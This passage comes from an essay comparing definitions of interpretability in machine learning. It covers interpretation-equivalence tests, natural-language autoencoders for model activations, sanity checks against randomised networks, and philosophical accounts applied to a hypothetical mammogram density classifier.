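*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) formally defines an interpretation as a simplified causal model of a network that reproduces the network's outputs on some task within a set margin of error. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

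Nobody can list every such network, so they use an indirect test. They make variants of each of the two networks by altering parts that have no effect on the task. Then they check whether a network's internal activity is more like that of its own variant than that of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should be the closer match about half the time, and the score is close to 1. If the variant is always the closer match, the score is 0.

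Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed four procedures that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same procedure scored high when compared with each other. The sorting procedures averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with the counting procedures. The test also worked on two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits to work out who receives a drink in a sentence about John and Mary. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them.

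The test can show that two networks share an interpretation before anyone knows what that interpretation is. If a small network and a large one match, researchers can work out the algorithm in the small one and apply it to the large one. Erasmus and colleagues' definition doesn't cover an interpretation that nobody has found, but their notion of interpretability as an ability can include this shortcut.

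Sun and Toneva also propose a measure of abstraction, which they call interpretive compression. It is the greatest distance between any two networks that implement the same interpretation *A*:

κ(*A*) = sup *d*(*F*, *F*′)

Here *F* and *F*′ are implementations of *A*, *d* measures how much their internal values differ on the task, and "sup" means the upper limit of those distances. An interpretation that includes every detail of a circuit fits only that circuit, so its compression is zero. Sun and Toneva call this the trivial interpretation, in which a circuit serves as its own interpretation, and say it is not very useful. It corresponds to Erasmus and colleagues' trivial case, where E′ is the same as E. At the other extreme, the statement "the network turns inputs into these outputs" fits every network with the same behaviour. Its compression is as high as possible, but it doesn't explain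 how any of those networks works.

More abstraction therefore does not always mean more understanding. The rotation algorithm is useful because it lies between the extremes, and the best level of abstraction depends on the reader. An engineer who wants to repair a node needs more detail than a student who wants to know how a network can add.

### Sentences in place of numbers

Nanda and colleagues' algorithm was hard to find and takes some mathematics to follow. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes a method that produces explanations in plain English with hardly any human effort. They applied it to several versions of Claude. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, takes the activations at one layer for one word or part of a word and turns these numbers into a short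 text. A second copy, the reconstructor, estimates the original numbers from the text alone. Training rewards both copies for making the estimates as close as possible to the originals.

The finished systems recovered between 60 and 80 per cent of the variation in the numbers. In one example, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words in the text to fit "mouse" instead, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into numbers. When they added the difference between the two sets of numbers to the model's activations, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or a similar rhyme about half the time.

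The verbalizer easily produces readable text because it first learns to imitate summaries written by another model, and a penalty keeps it near that style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reward itself does not require the text to be readable or related to the meaning of the numbers. The texts sometimes contain falsehoods. Given a passage about a royal dynasty, for example, the verbalizer may name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the texts for recurring themes and check important findings with other methods.

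Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to pick out the right numbers. A false description can also pick them out. A waiter may bring the bill to the right table for "the man in the blue hat" even if the hat is green. Similarly, if the verbalizer always swapped "mouse" and "rabbit", the reconstructor could learn the swap and recover the numbers just as well.

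They prefer tests that don't depend on the explanation. In an earlier experiment, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature that seemed to stand for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had still answered "Austin", that would have been evidence against their explanation. Šekrst and Geld accept that the "mouse" experiment shows a causal connection between the activations and the rhyme. But they think such experiments don't establish what the activations are, which could be, for instance, a belief, a record of the instructions or a mere tendency to produce certain words.

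The texts can still contain real information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether they reveal things that a model doesn't report when asked, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. This shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it when it writes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require both before they call a pattern of activations a representation.

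*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a way to reduce false statements. One model reconstructs the original passage from the activations, without being given the questions. A separate model then answers the questions using only the reconstruction. This may reduce errors about the passage, but even an accurate reconstruction doesn't explain how the network processed it.

The definition is harder to apply to these texts than to the addition network, because the verbalizer starts from a list of numbers, which is not an explanation. One could insert its text into a trace of the whole calculation, as "radiologically white tissue" replaced the variable *v* in Erasmus and colleagues' example. That would be an interpretation, provided someone showed that the text correctly describes the numbers it replaces. Until then, it is more natural to say, as Beisbart and Räz do, that researchers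 have a model and want to understand it.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures, because it tested so many places that some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Heat maps can look convincing even when the network's weights have been randomised, and methods for finding features, circuits and algorithms have all produced plausible results for random networks. In one demonstration, a simple classifier had some success telling positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of an untrained language model.

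Under the definition, such a result is an E′ that people find easy to understand but that has no sound link to E. A random network still has an interpretandum, because it has a full trace. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same method on comparison networks, such as randomised or half-trained ones, and trusting a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the real network. Twenty randomised networks can be enough for a basic test.

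While Nanda and colleagues' network was still memorising, the five frequencies it later used did not yet help it with new sums. Their method therefore did not find the algorithm in a network that lacked it.

Several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well, and comparison networks do not solve this problem. Large networks often contain more than one pathway that can produce the same output on its own. If researchers disable one, another takes over, and they may wrongly conclude that the first did nothing. Studies of small networks have found many incompatible circuits that were all faithful and all as small as possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a single ur-explanation, but even if they are right, the available evidence may not show which candidate it is. Erasmus and colleagues' definition allows many interpretations of one explanation, so it can include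 both the rotations and the overlapping groups, but it gives no rule for choosing between contradictory candidates.

### What would decide the complaint

The complaint is correct about usage. Sun and Toneva, for instance, use "interpretation" for the algorithm that explains a model's decisions, and they talk about interpreting models. But such uses cannot refute Erasmus and colleagues, who set out to give a confused word a clearer meaning.

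The more serious objection is that researchers have no earlier explanation to work from. Whether that is true in a given case depends on whether someone could already derive the thing to be explained from what the researchers had, and whether the researchers used that derivation to find or check the new explanation. Both conditions hold for a single answer from the addition network. The network's sudden improvement during training could not be derived from the finished weights alone. For the sentences about Claude's activations, a derivation from the weights exists, but the verbalizer does not use it.

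A philosopher who thinks an explanation must be short enough to grasp will reject even the first case, because nobody can grasp 227,000 weights. For everyone else, the complaint is stronger the more research resembles the second and third cases. Nobody can search through billions of weights by hand, so work on large models increasingly starts from activations and behaviour, and the definition describes less and less of it.

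## Rival definitions applied to the same classifier

Most other definitions of interpretability do not require an explanation to start from. Some writers apply the word to a network, others to its output or to how well its users can predict it. They can therefore agree with Erasmus and colleagues on the facts about the density classifier but disagree about whether it is interpretable. Erasmus and colleagues call the classifier interpretable to a radiologist if someone can turn the full calculation behind a rating into an explanation that the radiologist finds easier to understand, such as a heat map, and can show how the two are connected.

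### Understanding the network itself

Beisbart and Räz treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms for, very roughly, the degree to which people understand a machine-learning algorithm. They suggest that this understanding may be objectual, meaning a grasp of how a whole subject fits together, because that includes answers to many kinds of question, of which "Why did the network rate this image as dense?" is only one.

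By this standard, the classifier is slightly interpretable. The engineer knows its design and how the training worked, and the radiologist may know which images tend to confuse it, but neither knows what features it picks up on. Beisbart and Räz don't say how to measure the degree of interpretability. They expect philosophical work on understanding to help, though they allow that it may not produce a unified picture. Erasmus and colleagues also don't say what makes one explanation more understandable than another.

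Fleisher also relies on understanding but distinguishes interpretability from explainability. A system is interpretable if the relevant stakeholders can understand it, including its developers, the people who deploy it and, most importantly, the people its decisions affect. A system is explainable if it comes with an explanation that enables stakeholders to understand why it made a decision. The classifier is not interpretable in this sense because most patients lack the technical knowledge to understand it, and even developers who know how every node works often can't tell what a particular layer contributes.

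Suppose the hospital adds a heat map that helps people see why the network rated an image as dense. Fleisher would say that the classifier is now explainable but still not interpretable, while Erasmus and colleagues would say that it was already explainable and is now interpretable. These nearly opposite labels describe the same facts, and so far neither gives the hospital a reason to act differently.

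The list of stakeholders matters more. If a system has to be understandable to all of them, one that only its engineers understand is not interpretable. Erasmus and colleagues would call it interpretable to the engineers but not to patients. A law requiring interpretable systems would therefore be much stricter under Fleisher's definition, and a hospital would have to test whether patients, as well as staff, understand the system.

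### Judging understanding by use

Páez would rather speak of "understandable AI" than try to define "explanation" for neural networks. Rule lists, decision trees and sets of typical examples have little in common as explanations, but all are meant to help people understand a system, and he would judge them by whether they do.

He holds that to understand a complex object, a person must be able to identify its parts and how they depend on one another, well enough to use that knowledge. In an example he takes from De Regt, a student who answers that carbon dioxide causes global warming has named the right cause, but does not understand the warming without some model of the climate that connects the two.

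People can use such knowledge to work out what would have happened under different conditions, or to fix a system, improve it, profit from it or game it. An engineer who finds out why the ratings are too high on a new X-ray machine and corrects them shows one sort of understanding, while a dishonest clinic that knew exactly how much to brighten a scan to turn "scattered" into "dense" would show another. Páez denies that there is a single benchmark and points out that standards of intelligibility have changed even within physics. In the seventeenth century, physicists found a theory of motion intelligible only if bodies acted on each other by contact, but after Newton's success, physicists came to regard action at a distance as a model of intelligibility.

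The question about the classifier then becomes a set of performance tests, one for each group of users. These tests are easier to act on than a degree of insight, but success at work is a poor measure of understanding. A radiologist who accepts every rating without looking will usually be right, because the network is usually right. Páez can answer that this radiologist hasn't identified any parts or connections. But then the hospital has to test for that knowledge directly, for instance with questions about altered images, and can't rely on how well radiologists do with the program in the clinic.

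Páez accepts stand-ins that are only "true enough", so he and Erasmus and colleagues disagree about substance as well as terminology. If a short list of rules about average brightness helped radiologists anticipate the ratings, Páez could accept the rules without further checks, even if the network never computes average brightness. Erasmus and colleagues would have the engineer also check whether the rules explain anything about the network.

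### Whether anyone needs the concept

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) doubts that people need to settle what "interpretability" means. She argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a proposed formal definition captures it. People often want interpretability only as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. If they insist on it in those cases, they mistake one possible solution for the problem and overlook the others.

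The hospital could take this advice. To check whether the classifier does badly on scans from a new machine, it could have several radiologists rate a few hundred of those scans and compare their ratings with the network's. To check whether the network is less accurate for some groups of women than for others, it could make the same comparison within each group. Neither check requires looking at weights or heat maps. Grote takes a similar approach to medical programs in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He considers opacity a problem only insofar as it may undermine efforts to make sure that a model works beyond the data it learned from, or to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together.

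Krishnan's argument also gains some support from science. Beisbart and Räz describe the philosopher Emily Sullivan's case study of a network that identifies melanoma, a skin cancer. Sullivan argues that scientists can use such a network to understand melanoma better even if they know little about its inner workings. In her view, "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence about how the model relates to the disease, limits their understanding. More research on melanoma could reduce that uncertainty without making the network any less opaque.

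Beisbart and Räz think Krishnan's conclusion is too quick, for two reasons. One is that interpretability may have value in itself, as understanding does in science. This reason is weak for the density classifier, because they themselves say that scientists seek to understand only phenomena they find worth studying, and hardly anyone wants to understand this network for its own sake.

Their better reply is that interpretability may be a useful all-purpose means, like money. People seldom want money for its own sake either, but it would be odd to tell them to think only about food and rent rather than money. Zachary Lipton listed five goals that interpretability might serve: trust in a model, finding causes in the world, judging whether a model will work elsewhere, learning more about a decision, and fairness.

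Whether the comparison holds depends on whether the same understanding serves several of these goals, which it sometimes does. Suppose an engineer discovers that the network responds to a faint haze in the new machine's images. The hospital can then explain the high ratings and watch for other machines that produce haze, and radiologists know which scans to check more carefully. A test on the new machine's scans would have shown only that the ratings were too high. But statistics are enough to show whether the network is equally accurate across groups, and understanding becomes useful only when someone has to fix a difference.

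So interpretability is worth defining, but the reply doesn't answer Krishnan's complaint that the word is imprecise. Money works as an all-purpose means partly because people agree on how to count it, and an imprecise word lacks that kind of agreement.

### What the rating means to its reader

A patient who reads "dense" on a report may care less about the network than about what to do next. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), bases its definition of interpretation on this need. An interpretation puts the output in context by relating it to the system's purpose and to the user's goals, values and preferences. Broniatowski distinguishes this from an explanation, which accurately describes the mechanism that led to the output, often so that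 someone can improve the system.

When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's computer detected irregular fuel flow. The interpretation for the driver is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. In a medical example, a program estimates a 5 to 10 per cent chance that a patient's infection is bacterial and advises against antibiotics. The explanation lists the patient's symptoms, the weight the program gives each one, and the weighted total. The interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm others by promoting resistance.

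Broniatowski bases the distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory about memory and decisions. According to it, people store information at several levels of precision at once and prefer to decide using the least precise level that still makes a meaningful distinction, called the gist. Finding the gist takes background knowledge. For example, one program might sort cases into two equally common classes correctly 26.7 per cent of the time, and another 52.4 per cent. A novice will prefer the second, but an expert will see that it is hardly better than tossing a coin and that reversing all the first program's answers would make them right 73.3 per cent of the time.

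For the mammogram, an interpretation might be that the patient's tissue raises her risk of cancer somewhat and could hide a tumour on the image, so she may want to ask her doctor about another kind of scan. By this definition, the classifier is easily interpretable to patients. The hospital can check this without having its engineers study the network, by asking readers of the letter what the rating means for them and what they would do about it.

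Broniatowski's definition differs in substance from that of Erasmus and colleagues. They want to make it easier to understand why the network gave a rating, whereas Broniatowski's letter tells the patient what the rating means for her. The letter would be just as clear if haze had caused a wrong rating. Broniatowski would call a program with many errors a poor classifier for its purpose, but someone would have to find the errors another way.

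One of Broniatowski's examples is closer to Erasmus and colleagues' definition. A program recommends rejecting someone who has applied to rent a home. The explanation gives the program's equation and its coefficients. The interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history, and the remedy is to build one. This advice is good only if the missing history lowered the score, so the interpreter has to know something about the mechanism. The applicant receives a simpler explanation of the decision.

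Zhong holds that people can interpret anything they can make sense of, and divides the work between two people instead of two types of content. An analyst first interprets the available evidence by working out what it means, then explains it by conveying an account of it to someone else. Zhong calls these steps "sense-reading" and "sense-giving", terms borrowed from research on knowledge management. The recipient then has to interpret the account, so interpretation happens both before and after explanation.

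Zhong doesn't label whole systems as interpretable or not. The classifier gets a separate verdict for each thing that someone might try to understand:

- The data: a radiologist can read a mammogram easily, and most patients cannot.
- The model: the engineer understands the layout, but nobody understands what most of the weights do.
- The result: whether the hospital can explain a rating depends on the question and the audience.
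- The explanation: whether a patient can follow the letter is something the hospital has to find out from patients.

Zhong also allows for post-hoc interpretability, the capacity to learn more about a trained model by using an additional method, such as LIME. The last item on the list is close to what Erasmus and colleagues call understandability. Zhong therefore disagrees with them mostly about which step should be called "interpretation", and one could translate either vocabulary into the other.

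Zhong's more practical proposal is to keep a record for every claim in an explanation, listing its source, the operation that produced it, its assumptions and its limits. If the radiologist's heat map came from greying out patches, the record would include this, and a reader could see that the method could not detect a haze over the whole image. A complete record shows readers what to check but, as Zhong acknowledges, it does not show that an explanation is correct or that anyone understands it.

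### Translating and then predicting

None of these definitions includes an exact test. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that this has held the field back, because researchers can't verify that a model is interpretable or design one to be. They borrow the idea of symmetry from mathematics, where it means a change that preserves a structure, such as rotating a square by a quarter turn. They propose four symmetries and count a model as interpretable to a given user only if it satisfies all of them.

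They call the central one inference equivariance. In simplified form, let *f* be the program, let τ translate its inputs and outputs into the user's terms, and let *h* be a mental model that the user is able to form. For every input *x*:

τ(*f*(*x*)) = *h*(τ(*x*))

On the left, someone runs the program and translates its answer. On the right, someone translates the input and the user predicts the answer. The translated answer and the user's prediction must always match.

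Suppose a simple program takes two inputs, one for each breast, with 1 meaning dense and 0 meaning not dense. It outputs 1, meaning "take a second look", when exactly one breast is dense. One radiologist thinks the program checks whether the two breasts differ. Another thinks each dense breast makes a second look more likely.

| Left | Right | Program's output, translated | Prediction: "It looks for a difference" | Prediction: "Each dense breast adds to the chance" |
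|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no second look | no second look | no second look |
| 1 | 0 | second look | second look | second look |
| 0 | 1 | second look | second look | second look |
| 1 | 1 | no second look | no second look | second look |

The first radiologist's predictions always match the program's output. The second radiologist's predictions fail in the last row, where both breasts are dense. No adjustment would fix this, because the second radiologist assumes that each dense breast adds to the chance of a second look, so if one on either side is enough, two must be as well. Barbiero and colleagues use a version of the same function with probabilities. It is interpretable to a researcher whose mental models can also be nonlinear, but not to a student who can reason only in linear terms.

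This check takes four rows. For a black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels, it would take 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues say that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. It actually falls short by a factor of about 10⁵⁰, but nobody could run the check anyway. The other three symmetries are supposed to make it manageable and to rule out lucky matches:

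- Information invariance: the model keeps only the information that the task needs. Formally, there is a much smaller summary *Z* of the input *X* such that I(*Y*; *X* | *Z*) = 0, which means that for anyone who knows *Z*, *X* reveals nothing more about the output *Y*.
- Concept-closure invariance: the model's terms and the user's terms pick out the same things. Translating "black" as the French "noir" is sound, but translating it as "un" is not.
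- Structural invariance: the model belongs to a class of models that the user can reason about. For a user who can think only in linear terms, it has to be linear.

The density classifier does best on information invariance. Its last layer works from 512 numbers, so an engineer who has those numbers learns nothing more about the scores from the image's 50,176 pixels. But nobody trained the 512 numbers to stand for anything a radiologist would recognise, so there is no reason to expect concept-closure invariance. Structural invariance fails too, because a radiologist would expect more dense tissue never to lower the rating, and nothing in the network guarantees this. Barbiero and colleagues say such a guarantee is essential in cases such as medical risk scores, and conclude that unconstrained deep networks are not interpretable there, however accurate.

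The classifier is therefore not interpretable to the engineer, the radiologist or the patient, and a heat map cannot change this. Barbiero and colleagues exclude LIME and similar methods because these methods work on the original inputs and do not guarantee a smaller summary. To meet their definition, the hospital would need a different classifier. It might first estimate quantities that radiologists already use, such as how much of the breast is white and how the white areas are spread, and then combine them by a rule in which more white tissue never lowers the rating. By contrast, Erasmus and colleagues valued their definition partly because it lets a hospital keep its complex network.

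### Whether the symmetries supply the missing test

Erasmus and colleagues can already use the what-if test to compare how well a user predicts the network's outputs with the old explanation and with the new one. Inference equivariance is stricter because it requires the user's predictions to match the network's outputs on every input. It also needs no separate clause to rule out exact calculation by computer, because nobody can hold 11 million weights in a mental model.

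However, the definition requires only that the user could form a matching mental model, even if they never have. A mathematician could prove that some simple rule matches the program perfectly, and the program would pass even if no radiologist had ever thought of that rule. Barbiero and colleagues also assume that someone has already described which mental models the user can form. For real radiologists, someone has to find this out, which is the same psychological question that Erasmus and colleagues left to social scientists.

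In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) explicitly separate what can be checked without a user study from what cannot. They reduce the symmetries to three and turn each into a quantity that is zero when the symmetry holds, so whether a model satisfies them can be checked mathematically or by measurement. User studies are needed to find out which requirements suit a given group of users and whether people can in fact predict the model.

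In one of their experiments, they took an image of a digit, made increasingly red copies, and tested whether three models that handle both images and text ranked the copies correctly. The models disagreed in most cases, and two of them sometimes changed their answer when the same two images appeared in the opposite order. A hospital could test the density classifier in a similar way, by giving it pairs of mammograms in which one clearly has more dense tissue and checking that the score for density is higher for that one. A failure would show that the score does not mean what radiologists think it means, although the test could not show that the network is interpretable.

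They also measured how much a model's output depends on concepts that people know, on a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). When the language model Qwen2.5 wrote out its reasoning along with an answer, the score stayed above 0.8, so the written reasoning had little to do with how the model computed its answer. For Steerling-8B, a language model built around some 33,000 labelled concepts, the score fell below 0.1 once they counted the 500 or so most active ones. Its output therefore depended much more on known concepts, although 500 are still too many for a person to keep track of.

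Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability results from poor design. Their results with language models support a weaker claim. A small model limited to predicting text from labelled concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model (perplexity is roughly how badly a model predicts real text). They closed most of the gap by adding a second component that could use any other information, but the concepts alone then no longer determined what the model wrote. With that component switched off, the model did about as badly as the one limited to concepts.

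The symmetries give Erasmus and colleagues a good measure of success and a reason to specify the intended users, but do not show which explanations real people find easier to understand.

### Structure and scientific content

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define interpretability, for their own field, as the ability to understand, or approximate, a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output. Explainability, which concerns scientific content, is the ability to map that interpretation onto what scientists already know about the subject. Interpretability concerns structure, so Newton's law of gravitation would be just as interpretable with a different gravitational constant, because its form would be the same.

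They start from the principle that machine-learning models differ from older scientific models only in size, so physicists can ask the same questions about both. Newtonian gravity is interpretable and explainable. A network is interpretable but not explainable if people can look at its filters but cannot relate them to anything physical. A model generally cannot be explainable without being interpretable, because scientists have to identify some part or behaviour of it before they can connect that to what they know. A closed commercial language model is neither interpretable nor explainable.

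Under this definition, the density classifier is partly interpretable to its engineers, who can view its filters and see which patterns activate them. It becomes explainable if they can connect those patterns with what radiologists know about glandular and fatty tissue. The engineers would check what activates the filters by experimenting on the network, and check the connection to tissue by comparing the results with medical knowledge.

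Gambhir and colleagues place interpretation before explanation, while Erasmus and colleagues reverse the order. In an example from Erasmus and colleagues, a researcher discovers that the variable *v* stands for radiologically white tissue. They call this step an interpretation, but Gambhir and colleagues would call the same step an explanation because it connects part of a model with knowledge of the subject.

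Physicists don't all use the words in this way. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) remarks that explanations are effective only "if we can interpret them", which is close to the view of Erasmus and colleagues. According to *Machine Learning for Multi-messenger Probes of New Physics and Cosmology* (2026), interpretability means presenting some of a model's properties in terms people can understand, and it always involves data. Gambhir and colleagues hold that interpretability has nothing to do with data. An engineer who studied the classifier's filters without looking at any mammograms could be interpreting it by their definition, but not by the one that requires data.

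### The verdicts, and what a hospital would do

| Definition | Is the classifier interpretable, and to whom? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Erasmus and colleagues | Yes, to any user for whom someone can produce an easier explanation | Test the user with both explanations, and check the link between them |
| Beisbart and Räz | Slightly; more to the engineer than to the patient | No test; it depends on a theory of understanding |
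| Fleisher | No, because not even its developers fully understand it | Find out whether developers, staff and patients can understand it |
| Páez | "Understandable" to whoever can use knowledge of how it works | Set tasks for each group of users |
| Krishnan | Better to ask whether it is accurate and fair | Test accuracy and fairness directly |
| Broniatowski | Yes, to a patient who gets a clear letter | Ask what the rating means for the patient's decisions |
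| Zhong | The image is, to a radiologist; most of the weights are not, to anyone | Trace each claim to its evidence, then test the reader |
| Barbiero and colleagues | No, to none of the three users | Verify four symmetries for a described user |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Partly, to the engineer | Study the structure; relating it to medical knowledge tests explainability |

One way to tell a verbal disagreement from a real one is to imagine that the hospital can fund only one project. Erasmus and colleagues would find out what the network responds to and describe it in terms that radiologists know. Beisbart and Räz, Zhong, and Gambhir and colleagues could all choose the same research, and would disagree only about what to call it.

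The other authors would spend the money differently. Barbiero and colleagues would have engineers replace the network. Broniatowski's definition would favour better letters to patients. Krishnan would pay for accuracy tests on new machines and different groups of women. Páez would test the radiologists, whatever the engineers had given them. A hospital with enough money could do all of this, though there is little point in explaining a network it is about to replace.

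The danger is greatest when a contract or a law requires an "interpretable" system without defining the word. A company could meet Broniatowski's definition with a well-written letter, without knowing why its network gives the ratings it does. It would fail Barbiero and colleagues' definition even if every radiologist in the hospital found its heat maps helpful.
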